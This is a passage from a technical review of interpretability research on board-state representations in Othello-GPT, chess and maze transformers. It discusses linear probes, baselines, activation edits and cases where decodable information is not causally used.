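Less than a year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned the second half of that conclusion by testing linear probes on the same network with different labels. The probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. Their accuracy was 90.9% after the first layer, 98.3% after the fourth and 99.6% after the seventh. Linear probes using the black and white labels stayed at about 75% in the paper's tests.

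The relabelling matters because the turn passes from one player to the other. For an occupied square, let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc is "mine" and $-1$ if it is "yours", and let $p$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. The disc's colour, with $+1$ for black, is then

$$c = p\,m.$$

Suppose the network stores $m$ along some direction in its activations. A linear probe can read $m$ from that direction, but to get the colour $c$ it would have to multiply $m$ by $p$, and a weighted sum can't multiply two quantities together. Black is to move in about half of all positions, so on average the direction that gives $m$ perfectly is almost no help in predicting $c$. A nonlinear probe can approximate the product, which is why Li and colleagues' second probe succeeded. A linear probe for black and white would also have worked if they had trained it only on positions with Black to move.

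The opening moves C5 and C6 show how "mine" and "yours" differ from black and white as labels. D4 is black throughout, but it is "yours" after C5, when White is to move, and "mine" after C6, when Black is to move. C6 flips D5 from black to white, but D5 is "yours" both before and after the move. A disc's "mine" or "yours" label therefore changes with every move unless the move flips the disc.

Representing the board in terms of "mine" and "yours" suits the task because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players, so the network needs only one version of it. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, alternating between odd and even positions, which fits this scheme.

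In terms of the formal definition, the researchers changed the modelling function $\varphi_1$, which is their description of the world, and kept the reader linear. A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose an unsuitable description. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity. If it stores the square of a distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law, it represents squared distance linearly but distance itself nonlinearly.

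Researchers could abuse the freedom to change what a probe predicts, just as they could abuse the freedom to use a wider class of probes. If they tried thousands of targets, they would eventually find one that a linear probe could read. Here the change only uses whose turn it is, a single yes-or-no fact applied in the same way to all 64 squares, so it can't explain the rise in accuracy from 75% to 99.6% on new games.

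The network also has to infer whose turn it is. The move list doesn't mark passes, and after a pass the same player moves twice in a row, so counting moves gives the wrong answer. Garg found that the network's first choice was legal in 98.67% of positions that followed a pass, compared with 99.94% overall, so it evidently handles most passes correctly.

Linear probes can also show where in the network information about the board is computed. A linear probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's attention and 98.9% just after it. Attention heads copy information about earlier moves into the sequence's last position, and the copied vectors point almost directly away from the probe's "empty" direction. Computing which player owns each disc takes more layers. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs the latest move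 flipped, and that this can be decoded most accurately with a linear probe after the sixth layer.

### How much of the score comes from tracking flips

An accuracy of 99.6% needs a baseline for comparison, since some of the board is easy to guess. Garg computed baselines by predicting each square's label from summaries of the move list that don't simulate flips. A summary with only the move number and the square's location predicted the right label 62% of the time. The most detailed summary also included whether anyone had played on the square, which player it was and how long ago. This describes the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour, and it predicted the right label about 80% of the time.

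| Labels | Floor without flips | Linear probe | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Mine, yours, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for black and white does worse than a baseline that ignores flips, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks them. The probe for "mine" and "yours" closes nearly all of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, and by construction the gap is due entirely to flips. A baseline that guessed at flips using rules of thumb would score higher, and the probe would then close a smaller share of the gap.

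Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white recovered only 45%, with an accuracy of 89%. This reflects the probe more than the network, because Garg trained it on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original study, and treats the result as a lower bound. At the 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues reached, the share would be about 90%.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network holds a second copy of the board that these probes miss. Their linear probe scored 99.4% after the sixth layer. A three-way probe depends on only two directions per square, because adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change its prediction. They removed those two directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. It scored 33%, which they describe as no better than random and take as confirmation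 that the representation is unique.

The retrained probe's score of 33% is strangely low, since even a probe that found nothing could score about 46% by always answering "empty". Nanda and colleagues' linear probes also scored only 34% to 37% on an untrained network, although Li and colleagues' linear probes got over 70% of squares right on one. These scores may reflect how the researchers trained or scored the probes as well as what the activations contain. The 33% score is some evidence against a second linear copy at that layer and position, but it doesn't rule out a nonlinear copy, or one at an earlier position that attention can still reach.

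### The structure of the 192 directions

With three labels for each of 64 squares, a set of linear probes has 192 directions. Nothing in the method requires the direction for "C4 is mine" to have anything to do with the one for "C5 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the directions share parts. Their probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each label, and scores every combination as

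$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c, \qquad B = M(h),$$

where $M$ is a learned linear map that turns the activations $h$ into a small matrix $B$. The same three label vectors have to serve for the whole board.

The probe reached 99% accuracy with a vector of 52 numbers for each square and a vector of two numbers for each label. The labels need two dimensions, one to separate empty from occupied and the other to separate "mine" from "yours". The vectors for the squares form a curved surface that shows the board's rows and columns, although the network received no information about the board's layout.

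Lee and colleagues point out that their probe has 56,582 parameters, while the linear probes have 98,304. But only two directions per square matter, and those need 65,536 numbers, so the actual saving is modest. Lee and colleagues also show that the linear probes can be recovered from their probe's parameters. This is unsurprising for a version with 64 numbers per square, which can express any set of linear probes for this task. The shared structure does seem real, but the better evidence for it is that the probe still fits the board with only 52 numbers per square, and that the layout of the squares emerges from those numbers.

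### Other networks and other rules

Most of these results come from a single trained network, so it matters whether they hold for others. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full synthetic dataset, all of them chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. After training on 20,000 games, their error rates ranged from 24% to 42%. Previous training on text often made the models worse at the game. Even the models trained on the full dataset made errors in 3% to 6% of cases when they had to produce two moves in a row.

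To compare the models' representations, Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map from one model's last-layer features to another's. They report high similarity, and up to 99% accuracy without paired examples, and consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes that the models represent the board. This is doubtful, because the last layer sits just before the output, and networks trained to give the same predictions from the same moves should have similar features there whether or not they compute a board. The study does show that very different models can learn the game, but a probe for each square tests more directly whether they represent the board.

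In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks the same size as Othello-GPT on mixtures of two versions of Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. In another, trapped discs are removed from the board, and a player can move next to any of their own discs. A third keeps the normal rules but scrambles which token stands for which square.

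Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked for every game. In the network trained on both normal Othello and the scrambled version, the probe directions for the two games were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. A single rotation of each layer's directions raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. The network had therefore learned the same arrangement of squares for both games, but in different orientations.

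Mixing rules also means one list of moves can describe two different boards. When the list was legal under both normal Othello and the outermost-discs variant, probes could decode both boards, and the probe directions for the two games differed most for the squares where the boards were most likely to differ. A separate probe for which game was being played did no better in layers 1 to 4 than a probe given only the moves, but was about 90% accurate from layer 5 on.

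The variant with disappearing discs gave a different result. Long move lists that are legal in both games almost never come from that variant, so a network can predict moves almost as well by treating them all as normal Othello. On such lists, a probe for the normal board was about 99% accurate at layer 5, while a probe for the variant's board was only about 67% accurate. Given the rules, either board can be worked out from the moves, but only the one useful for prediction was easy to decode from the network.

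### Legal moves before a complete board

If the network works out the board first and then uses it to find legal moves, the board should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by finding the first layer at which the linear probes got all 64 squares right and the first layer at which the $N$ highest-scoring moves were exactly the $N$ legal ones. To get move scores at each layer, they converted its activations the way the network normally does only at the end.

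Early in the game, the board was usually correct at an earlier layer than the legal moves. From about move 30, the order was sometimes reversed, and this became more common towards the end.

This may be partly because the probe has to get all 64 squares right. If it is 99.4% accurate on each square and its errors are independent, it gets the whole board right only 68% of the time. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried looser standards, such as requiring only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the discs that make each legal move possible, but the moves still often came before the board.

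They suggest that late in the game the network can use simpler methods. Few squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so knowing which squares are empty and a little about their neighbours may be enough. The probes also become less accurate late in the game. The experiment can't show whether the network doesn't complete the board because it has no need to, or relies on shortcuts because it struggles to complete the board.

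The comparison also covers only the last position, which isn't a cut. After 40 moves, even if the legal moves appear in column 40 before the board does, they could still depend on the board in column 39, which is only one move out of date. Late in the game, editing the board in the last position still changes the predicted moves, so the network still uses it.

Individual neurons show these shortcuts in more detail. Singh and colleagues describe a second-layer neuron, found by Lin and others in 2024, that responds when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the player who moved. This is a good guess, but it doesn't follow from the rules of Othello, because the move on A4 may have trapped discs in another direction and left these unchanged.

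Singh and colleagues looked for more such neurons by fitting decision trees that predict a neuron's activity from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. The trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. Many of these neurons respond to a particular pattern that makes a move legal, such as a line of the opponent's discs on one diagonal.

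Heuristics and a world model work together in this network, though people sometimes present them as alternatives. Many local rules estimate which player owns each square, and many others use those estimates to pick out legal moves. Such a system can be almost perfect on ordinary games and still fail on an unusual combination of discs that its rules don't cover.

Cao and colleagues asked whether the activations also show that a move broke the rules. They took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and trained linear probes on the activations after the sixth layer at that move. A probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Given one legal and one illegal move, it would score the illegal one higher about 94% of the time. Othello-GPT had never seen an illegal move in training, so nothing in its training directly required it to represent whether a move was illegal.

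A second probe, which also had to identify the rule that the move broke, was right 78% of the time. It was least accurate on moves to occupied squares, which seems surprising because occupancy is easy to decode. The lower accuracy may arise because the square holds a disc after the move whether or not it was occupied before, so the probe needs information about the earlier board.

Cao and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels, based on how much the activations change from one move to the next. Illegal moves tended to be followed by unusually small changes, but the sizes of the changes after legal and illegal moves overlapped a lot. Given one legal and one illegal move, the method correctly identified the illegal one about 68% of the time.

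### Chess

A chess probe assigns each square one of 13 labels: one of six kinds of piece in either colour, or empty. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on 94 million games from the website Lichess. Its recommended moves were legal 99.9% of the time, and most of the illegal ones came just after a pawn promotion, which is rare in the training data. Their linear probes had the following accuracies.

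| Layer | Starting vectors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6–8 | 9 | 10–11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 78 | 82 | 85 | 90 | 92 | 93 | 95 | 94 | 93 | 94 |

Much of the task is easy, because at least half of a chessboard is always empty and many pieces stay on their starting squares for a long time. A probe can therefore score 78% on the starting vectors, which contain only the latest token and its place in the game. The network's layers raise the score to 95%, which removes about three quarters of the errors but still leaves about three squares wrong on an average board. A baseline like Garg's, based on a summary of the moves, would make it clearer how much of the improvement comes from tracking pieces.

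These chess probes used absolute colours, and they worked far better than linear probes for black and white did in Othello. Differences between the games probably explain this. Chess pieces never change colour, and White and Black start on opposite sides of the board, so a piece's position is a much better clue to its colour. White's and Black's pawns also move in opposite directions, which makes absolute colour useful for a network to track. The best labels for one game may therefore be poor ones for another.

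Davis and colleagues found shared structure here too. The direction for "white knight" is close to the sum of the directions for "white" and "knight", which they obtained from separate probes for colour and piece type.

Another experiment compared different move orders that lead to the same position. If the network represents the position, its activations should be similar whatever the move order. The average cosine similarity between such pairs exceeded that of unrelated positions by 0.04 in the starting vectors and by 0.70 after the last layer. Move orders that reach the same position usually share most of their moves, so their activations would be somewhat similar even if the network did not represent the board. Still, we would expect the steady rise with depth if later layers increasingly represent the position itself.

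A chess model that usually makes legal moves can still have serious gaps. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and played against them with an opponent that always picks the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. It forced an illegal move in at least 97% of games from every model trained on random games. One of these models, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in only 17% of games when the opponent instead played the moves the model rated most likely. Training that model to report the board as well as predict moves didn't help against the first opponent, which forced an illegal move in 97.6% of games, compared with 97.2% without that training.

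General-purpose language models also seem to represent chess positions. *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (2026) describes probes on Qwen and Mistral models that had no extra training on chess. The probes were most accurate at layers 20 and 30. These models are a weaker test of whether a model can learn to represent the board from moves alone, because their training text probably included diagrams, commentary and explanations of the rules.

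## Editing experiments: does the network use the state a probe reads?

A linear probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations almost perfectly, but the network might still predict moves without using that information, just as the lamp network's output doesn't depend on the lamp. To test this, researchers edit the activations so that the probe reads a different board, then check whether the predicted moves change to match.

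Suppose Black opens with C5 and White answers C6. Black can now play C7, D6, E3 or F4. If the disc on C6 were black instead of white, C7 would become illegal, because no white disc would lie between it and C5. F3 would become legal, because it would trap the white discs on E4 and D5 against C6. The other three moves would stay legal. If the network relies on its representation of the board, changing C6 to black in its activations should make it stop predicting C7 and start predicting F3, even though the sequence of moves it was given is the same.

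### Ways to change one disc

A gradient edit adjusts the activations until the probe classifies C6 as holding a black disc. This works with nonlinear probes too, so the researcher doesn't need to know what form the representation takes. But the edit may change anything that affects the probe's output, including activations that later layers don't use.

With a linear probe, the researcher can simply add a direction. Black is to move, so a black disc is "mine", and the edit is

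$$x' = x + \alpha w,$$

where $w$ is the probe's direction for "C6 is mine" and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If this works, it shows that one particular direction affects the moves.

Deleting a direction from an activation $h$ is meant to test whether the network needs the information a probe reads along that direction. For a direction $w$ of length one, the edit is $h' = h - (h\cdot w)\,w$. If accuracy falls, the network seems to have needed that information.

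An interchange intervention copies part of the activations from one run into another. Suppose White answers E6 instead of C6 in a second game, which leaves D5 black. If $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the activations from the two games and $u$ is a direction of length one for D5, the swap is

$$h_a' = h_a + \big((h_b-h_a)\cdot u\big)\,u.$$

The inserted value is one that the network produces on a real game, although its combination with the rest of $h_a$ may be new. The swap must replace only part of the cut. If it replaced the whole cut, the network would give the output for the second game whether or not it uses the state the probe reads.

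In causal abstraction, researchers swap activations between many pairs of games to test whether the network matches an algorithm, such as one that works out the board and then lists the legal moves. The result depends on how they match activations to the algorithm's variables.

### One edit from start to finish

Li and colleagues made gradient edits at the last position only. They got the best results by starting after layer 4, so in each test they edited the outputs of layers 4 to 8. In the example, the network processes C5 and C6 normally through layer 4, and the probe classifies C6 as white. Gradient steps change the vector at the second position until the probe classifies C6 as black. Layer 5 then runs, and the researcher edits its output in the same way, repeating this after each layer through layer 8.

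The network converts the final vector into a score for each move. Four moves are legal on the edited board, so the test takes the four highest-scoring moves and counts as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. If the edit had no effect on the scores, the top four would include C7 and omit F3, which makes two errors.

Li and colleagues ran 1,000 tests with edited boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 with boards it can't. The example is in the second group because White has just played C6, so the disc there can't be black. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12 on reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on unreachable ones.

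Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment by adding a probe direction at every layer. They also tried erasing discs, which never happens in Othello. The average numbers of errors were:

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient edit | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Each list contains exactly as many moves as are legal, so every wrong move displaces a right one, which makes two errors. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means that at least 95% of the edits gave exactly the right list. An edit that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to do this, since it would have to remove C7, add F3 and leave three other moves in place.

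Li and colleagues also used edits to map which discs matter for a given move. They changed one square at a time and measured how far the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that made the move legal had the largest effects. In a network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as we would expect if it had learned something about good play.

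The error count is limited because it uses only the ranking of moves, so F3 could count as a success even with a far lower probability than the other three. Baldwin makes this criticism of Nanda's first experiments in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, a project that extends the earlier edits. In those experiments, newly legal moves got much lower probabilities than moves that had been legal all along. In one of Baldwin's examples, an edit flipped two discs and gave the new moves about the same probability as the others. The low probabilities may have come from the way Nanda made the edits rather than from a weak link between the network's representation of the board and its move predictions.

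Changing one square can also change another. When Baldwin flipped A1, the probe's reading of B2 flipped too, and the network gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the intended board but illegal on the board the probe read after the edit. Either the network's directions for the two squares overlap, or the probe had learned that A1 and B2 tend to match. Li and colleagues tried penalising changes to other squares during their gradient edits, but this didn't clearly help.

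Edits can also change quantities other than discs. Nanda and colleagues subtracted the direction for "this disc was just flipped", which cut the average error from 1.69 to 0.49. Baldwin changed the network's encoding of whose turn it was after the first layer. The board reading stayed the same at first, but the middle layers then rebuilt it to suit the other player, with some mistakes. The predicted moves were nearly right for that player, and the mistakes in the rebuilt board help to explain the two illegal ones. This is good evidence that the network uses the turn to compute the board and the board to choose moves.

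### Why edits span several layers

In one example, Li and colleagues flipped C4 at the last position after layer 5, but the probe read the original colour again after layer 6. Attention had copied the old board state from earlier positions, which the edit hadn't touched. They flipped C4 again at each later layer, and eventually the network stopped changing it back.

Editing at a later layer leaves fewer layers that could restore the old board, but also fewer that could use the new one. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, measured this with edits at a single layer. They took pairs of games that differed only in the last move, edited the activations from one so that a probe read the other's board, and compared the resulting move scores with those from the other game. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had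 almost no effect in the last two layers, although the probe was 99.5% accurate there, probably because the network had already done most of the computation that turns the board into moves.

A one-layer edit can still work very well. Baldwin's two-disc edit changed only layer 4 and needed little tuning. In a more drastic test, Baldwin replaced the entire 512-number vector with one calculated from the board of a different game. Baldwin chose the reading that the linear probe should give for every square, then calculated a vector that would produce those readings.

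Over roughly 28,000 such replacements, the network gave the least probability to illegal moves when the replacement came after layer 4 or 5. After earlier replacements, the network mostly reverted to the real game, while later ones lacked other information it needs to work out legal moves. The new vector contained only what the probe could express about the board, yet in the middle layers the network could still use it to separate most legal moves from illegal ones. This is stronger evidence that the network uses the state the probe reads than flipping a single disc, which leaves the rest of the vector intact.

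### Edits and cuts

In a formal test of causality, a researcher edits one cut and runs everything after it normally. Repeated edits at the last position don't fit this description. In their paper defining world models, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat them as edits to successive cuts, one after each layer, with each edit changing only the last position's part of its cut.

This account explains why the repeated edits work, but not what they prove. An edit after layer 5 overwrites some of what layer 5 computed from the previous edit, so the experiment tests a network that the researcher keeps correcting. The last few edits probably don't write the desired moves directly into the output, since Hazineh and colleagues found that edits in the last two layers did almost nothing by themselves.

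Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that someone might invent an edit that changes every position at one layer and works well. No one appears to have done this for a single disc, partly because it is hard to decide what the earlier positions should contain. If White has just played C6 and the edit is meant to make that disc black, the earlier positions have no legal history to represent.

The closest experiment changes the names of the squares instead of the board. Chawla and colleagues used their network trained on both normal and scrambled Othello. They fitted one rotation that maps its activations on the normal version to those on the scrambled one, using examples from every layer and position. They then gave the network normal games and applied the rotation to the residual stream at one layer.

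On their scale, 1 means perfect prediction of the scrambled version's moves and 0 means no better than guessing. Without the rotation, the network scored −2.9 because it confidently predicted moves in the wrong code. A rotation after any of the first seven layers brought the score close to 1. They describe rotating the whole stream, which suggests that they edited the full cut, but they don't explicitly say that the rotation covered every position.

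### Opening a passage in a maze

An edit to a maze-solving network nearly covers a whole cut. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to read a list of connections between neighbouring cells, followed by a start and a target, and to write the shortest path. In the first layer, attention heads copy the two cells of each connection to the semicolon that follows it, so the map of the maze is spread over many positions.

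Spies and colleagues looked for the map with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild an activation from a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. In one model, Terry, each connection had its own number in that list. In another, Stan, each connection was represented by two numbers, one active at semicolons in general and one for the specific connection. Earlier researchers had tried and failed to edit such networks with probe directions. Spies and colleagues suggest that in models like Stan, editing along a probe's direction would also have disturbed the general semicolon signal.

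The researchers opened a passage by setting the number for that connection to its highest observed value at every semicolon, at one layer. They closed a passage by setting the number to zero. An edit succeeded if the model then wrote the path that would be right in the changed maze. They tested 200 mazes for each connection, and opening passages worked better than closing them.

They suggest that the models rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Alternatively, later layers may restore a passage that the researcher closes, because they can still attend to the tokens for its two cells. Nothing in the input contradicts a passage that the researcher adds.

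Editing Stan's activations to open a passage worked in 35% of cases, but editing them to close one never worked. The closing tests began with an extra connection in the input, and Stan can't solve mazes whose connection lists are longer than those in its training data. However, it could sometimes use an extra connection added directly to its activations, so it can represent mazes with somewhat more connections than it can handle as input.

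Ordinary linear probes can give better edits than sparse autoencoders. Davis and colleagues report that, in a chess model, edits with linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 41% for edits based on a sparse autoencoder. Which tool works better probably depends on how the network stores its state.

### Deleting a direction may not delete the information

If a network stores a fact in two places, deleting one copy leaves the other. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example, $h = (y, y)$, in which the first number is set to zero. An existing probe that uses the first number then fails, but a newly trained probe can use the second. If later layers read the first number, the network's accuracy collapses even though $y$ is still available, and if they read the second, accuracy doesn't change even though they depend on $y$.

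Jiang trained small networks to track simple states, such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones or how deeply brackets are nested. After deleting a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by close to a third, although a new probe could still read the depth perfectly.

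A better test deletes one direction after another until no linear probe beats chance, then compares the damage with that from deleting as many random directions. In two pretrained models, removing all linearly readable information reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random directions reduced it by under 3%. This test still leaves in place any copy of the information that is encoded nonlinearly.

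Othello-GPT seems to be less redundant, since Singh and colleagues' retrained probe failed after the same kind of deletion.

### What a successful edit proves

Adding a vector can produce activations that no real game would, and a network's response to them may be poor evidence of how it normally behaves. The strength of the edit matters. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that to keep a chess model's output valid, edits should weaken exponentially as the game gets longer. When Baldwin made too strong an edit along a direction for a player's preferred corner, the network gave similar probabilities to all moves, legal or not.

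However, testing only with normal activations would not reveal that the lamp network doesn't use the lamp, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing outside the normal range. An edit outside that range may fail because it broke the network, but breakage is a poor explanation when the edit produces exactly the moves that are legal on an unreachable board.

A more troubling possibility is that an edit succeeds through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. According to Jiang, Makelov and colleagues found that changing a subspace can alter the output as if a feature had changed, when the edit actually works through a dormant parallel pathway.

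For example, let $s$ be $+1$ if the key is in the drawer and $-1$ if it is in the box. Suppose the activations are $h = (s, 0, s)$ and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always zero, so the network normally uses only $h_3$. A probe that computes $h_1 + h_2$ still recovers the key's location perfectly. If we replace the component along the probe's direction in a "drawer" run with the one from a "box" run, the activations change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(0, -1, 1)$. The output becomes $-1$, as if the key were in the box, even though the edit did not change $h_3$.

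Swapping the two parts separately exposes the problem, because neither swap changes the output. The output doesn't depend on $h_1$, and $h_2$ is zero in both runs. The risk is greatest when a researcher searches for the direction with the largest effect on the output, since that search would favour $h_2$. The Othello probes learned to predict the board without reference to the output, and this training gives little reason to put weight on a number that never varies.

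That protection isn't complete. Researchers often rescale activations to equal variance before training a probe, and converting the probe's weights back to the original scale enlarges the weights on activations that barely vary. In one pretrained model, Jiang found that activations varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one. Tuning edits to the output also weakens the protection. Lee and colleagues got almost no errors even when they changed several squares at once, but for each test case they tried every combination of ten strengths per square, which is 1,000 combinations for three squares. A fair comparison would give random directions the same number of attempts.

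Later layers can also compensate for an edit, as they did when they restored C4. Editing every layer overcomes the compensation, but then the size of the effect no longer shows how much the network normally relies on any one layer. Chawla and colleagues, who made their disc edits at all eight layers, say that such edits may go further than necessary and leave compensation as an open question.

A different objection applies to causal abstraction. Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted map can match almost any network to any algorithm. Such a map can act like a lookup table, assigning coordinates to the activations so that swapping the coordinate labelled "D5" always leads to an activation with the required output. Swaps can then succeed perfectly because of the map, whatever the network does with D5.

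The natural response is to restrict the map in advance, as with probes, often to linear maps. But this assumes that networks store information linearly, and it could rule out a correct account of a network that doesn't.

This objection applies much less to the Othello edits, because each uses a single direction from a probe trained only to read the board. Chawla and colleagues' results are also evidence that the map wasn't made to fit one case. They used probes trained on normal Othello to edit the board in variants with different rules. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with each variant's own probes, even in the variant where trapped discs disappear.

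## Cases where a state can be read but is not used, or is used but cannot be read

Editing the board state that a probe reads from Othello-GPT's activations changes the model's predicted moves to match. In other small networks, probing and editing often gave conflicting results. Sometimes a probe accurately read a fact from activations that seemed to have no effect on the output. In other cases, replacing an activation changed the output even though a probe had found little there.

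### Counting shapes in an image

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes in simple images. The trained network counted perfectly. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and gives each patch its own token position. The answer comes from one extra position, called CLS.

One study ran a network on pairs of images, such as one with shapes A and B and another with only A. It copied the activation at one position and layer from one run into the other and checked whether the answer changed. Separately, it trained linear probes to read the total count.

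| Layers | Probe at shapes' positions | Copying a shape's activation | Probe at CLS | Copying CLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Poor | Changes the answer if only one image has the shape | Poor | No effect |
| Middle | Mediocre, improving | Changes the answer even if both images have the shape | Above 90% | No effect |
| Final | Above 90% | No effect | Above 90% | Changes the answer |

In the middle layers, the probe couldn't reliably read the count from the activation at A's position, but copying that activation from the two-shape run into the one-shape run changed the answer from 1 to 2. Both images contain A, so the activation must carry some information about the rest of the image.

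Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the shapes' positions into CLS. A count copied into CLS at that stage has no lasting effect because later layers overwrite it, much as Othello-GPT restored a disc that researchers had flipped. By the final layers, the shapes' positions still hold the count, but attention no longer moves information from them into CLS.

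The architecture guarantees part of this result. After the last layer's attention, CLS is a cut by itself, so nothing at the other positions can reach the answer, including any leftover count a probe finds there. In the middle layers, neither CLS nor a single shape's position is a cut, so the failed edits to CLS don't show that the network ignores the count stored there.

The evidence for a state that is used but cannot be read is inconclusive. The probes were trained on only 750 images, with one activation of 768 numbers from each, so they may have missed a signal that a larger dataset would reveal. They also had to identify the exact count, while a rough signal that another shape is present may be enough to change an answer from 1 to 2. Copying the rectangle's activation from an image with three shapes into an image containing only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never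 to 3. This is consistent with a count spread over several positions, which a probe at one position would read poorly.

### Matching brackets

In a string such as ([{}]), each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, known as the top of the stack. The depth is the number of brackets open after each character, here 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. The networks chose the right closing bracket at least 98.2% of the time when the matching opening bracket was ten or more positions back.

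Probes on the final layer's output recovered the top of the stack perfectly. Their predictions correlated with the true values at 0.67 for depth, but only 0.35 for distance, which is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs. The distance probe's $R^2$ was −0.17, worse than always guessing the average, so these results are weak evidence that distance can be decoded.

In networks trained on harder versions of the task, deleting the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Deleting eight distance directions reduced it by 1.5 percentage points, while deleting eight random directions reduced it by 48.5. But the networks did rely on the top of the stack. In the second layer, at least 98% of the attention from closing brackets went to the matching opening bracket, which is the top of the stack. When Sharma and colleagues blocked that connection, accuracy fell by 96.7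 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random connection.

The paper concludes that the networks depend on this attention connection much more than on the depth and distance that probes recover. The conclusion about the connection is convincing, but the evidence against depth is incomplete. The accuracy measure covers only which type of bracket closes a distant pair, and the network doesn't need depth for that. Depth matters for predicting whether another bracket can open, since with ten already open the next one must close. A fairer test would check whether the edited network starts predicting opening brackets at the maximum depth.

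As Jiang points out, depth equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a linear probe can also read it from any activations that contain those counts, even if they don't represent the stack.

The location of the edits matters too. Sharma and colleagues took their probe directions from the final layer's output, after all attention had finished. At that point, the prediction at each position depends only on that position's own vector, so deleting the directions there shows what the last step needs, not what earlier steps used. When they removed the same kind of directions from the queries and keys that determine second-layer attention, the attention weight on the correct opening bracket fell by 0.78 or more. Depth and distance may therefore help attention find the right bracket and become unnecessary afterward. This evidence is only suggestive, because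 they report no comparison with random deletions for that test, and random deletions elsewhere in the network did a lot of damage.

Another of their experiments shows how a cut can produce a perfect score automatically. They changed the type of an opening bracket so that the network predicted the wrong closing one, then restored the original activation at the closing position. Restoring it before the second layer's attention recovered nothing, and restoring it afterwards recovered everything. They note that the architecture guarantees the full recovery, because by then everything that determines the prediction is at that position. The failure to recover anything earlier is more informative, because it shows that the bracket's type had not yet reached the closing position.

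This step happens in different layers in different networks. A network trained from a different random start did the matching in its first layer. The layer also varied in a small test on subject–verb agreement. Blocking the connection from subject to verb in the second layer reduced three networks' performance to chance, but a fourth network also used the first layer. If an edit to one layer has no effect, the mechanism may be in another layer.

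### An intermediate result that the output never receives

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, the answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

In base 16, for example, 255 is 15 sixteens plus 15 ones, so the answer is 15 for both $D=0$ and $D=1$. Three networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases they hadn't seen in training.

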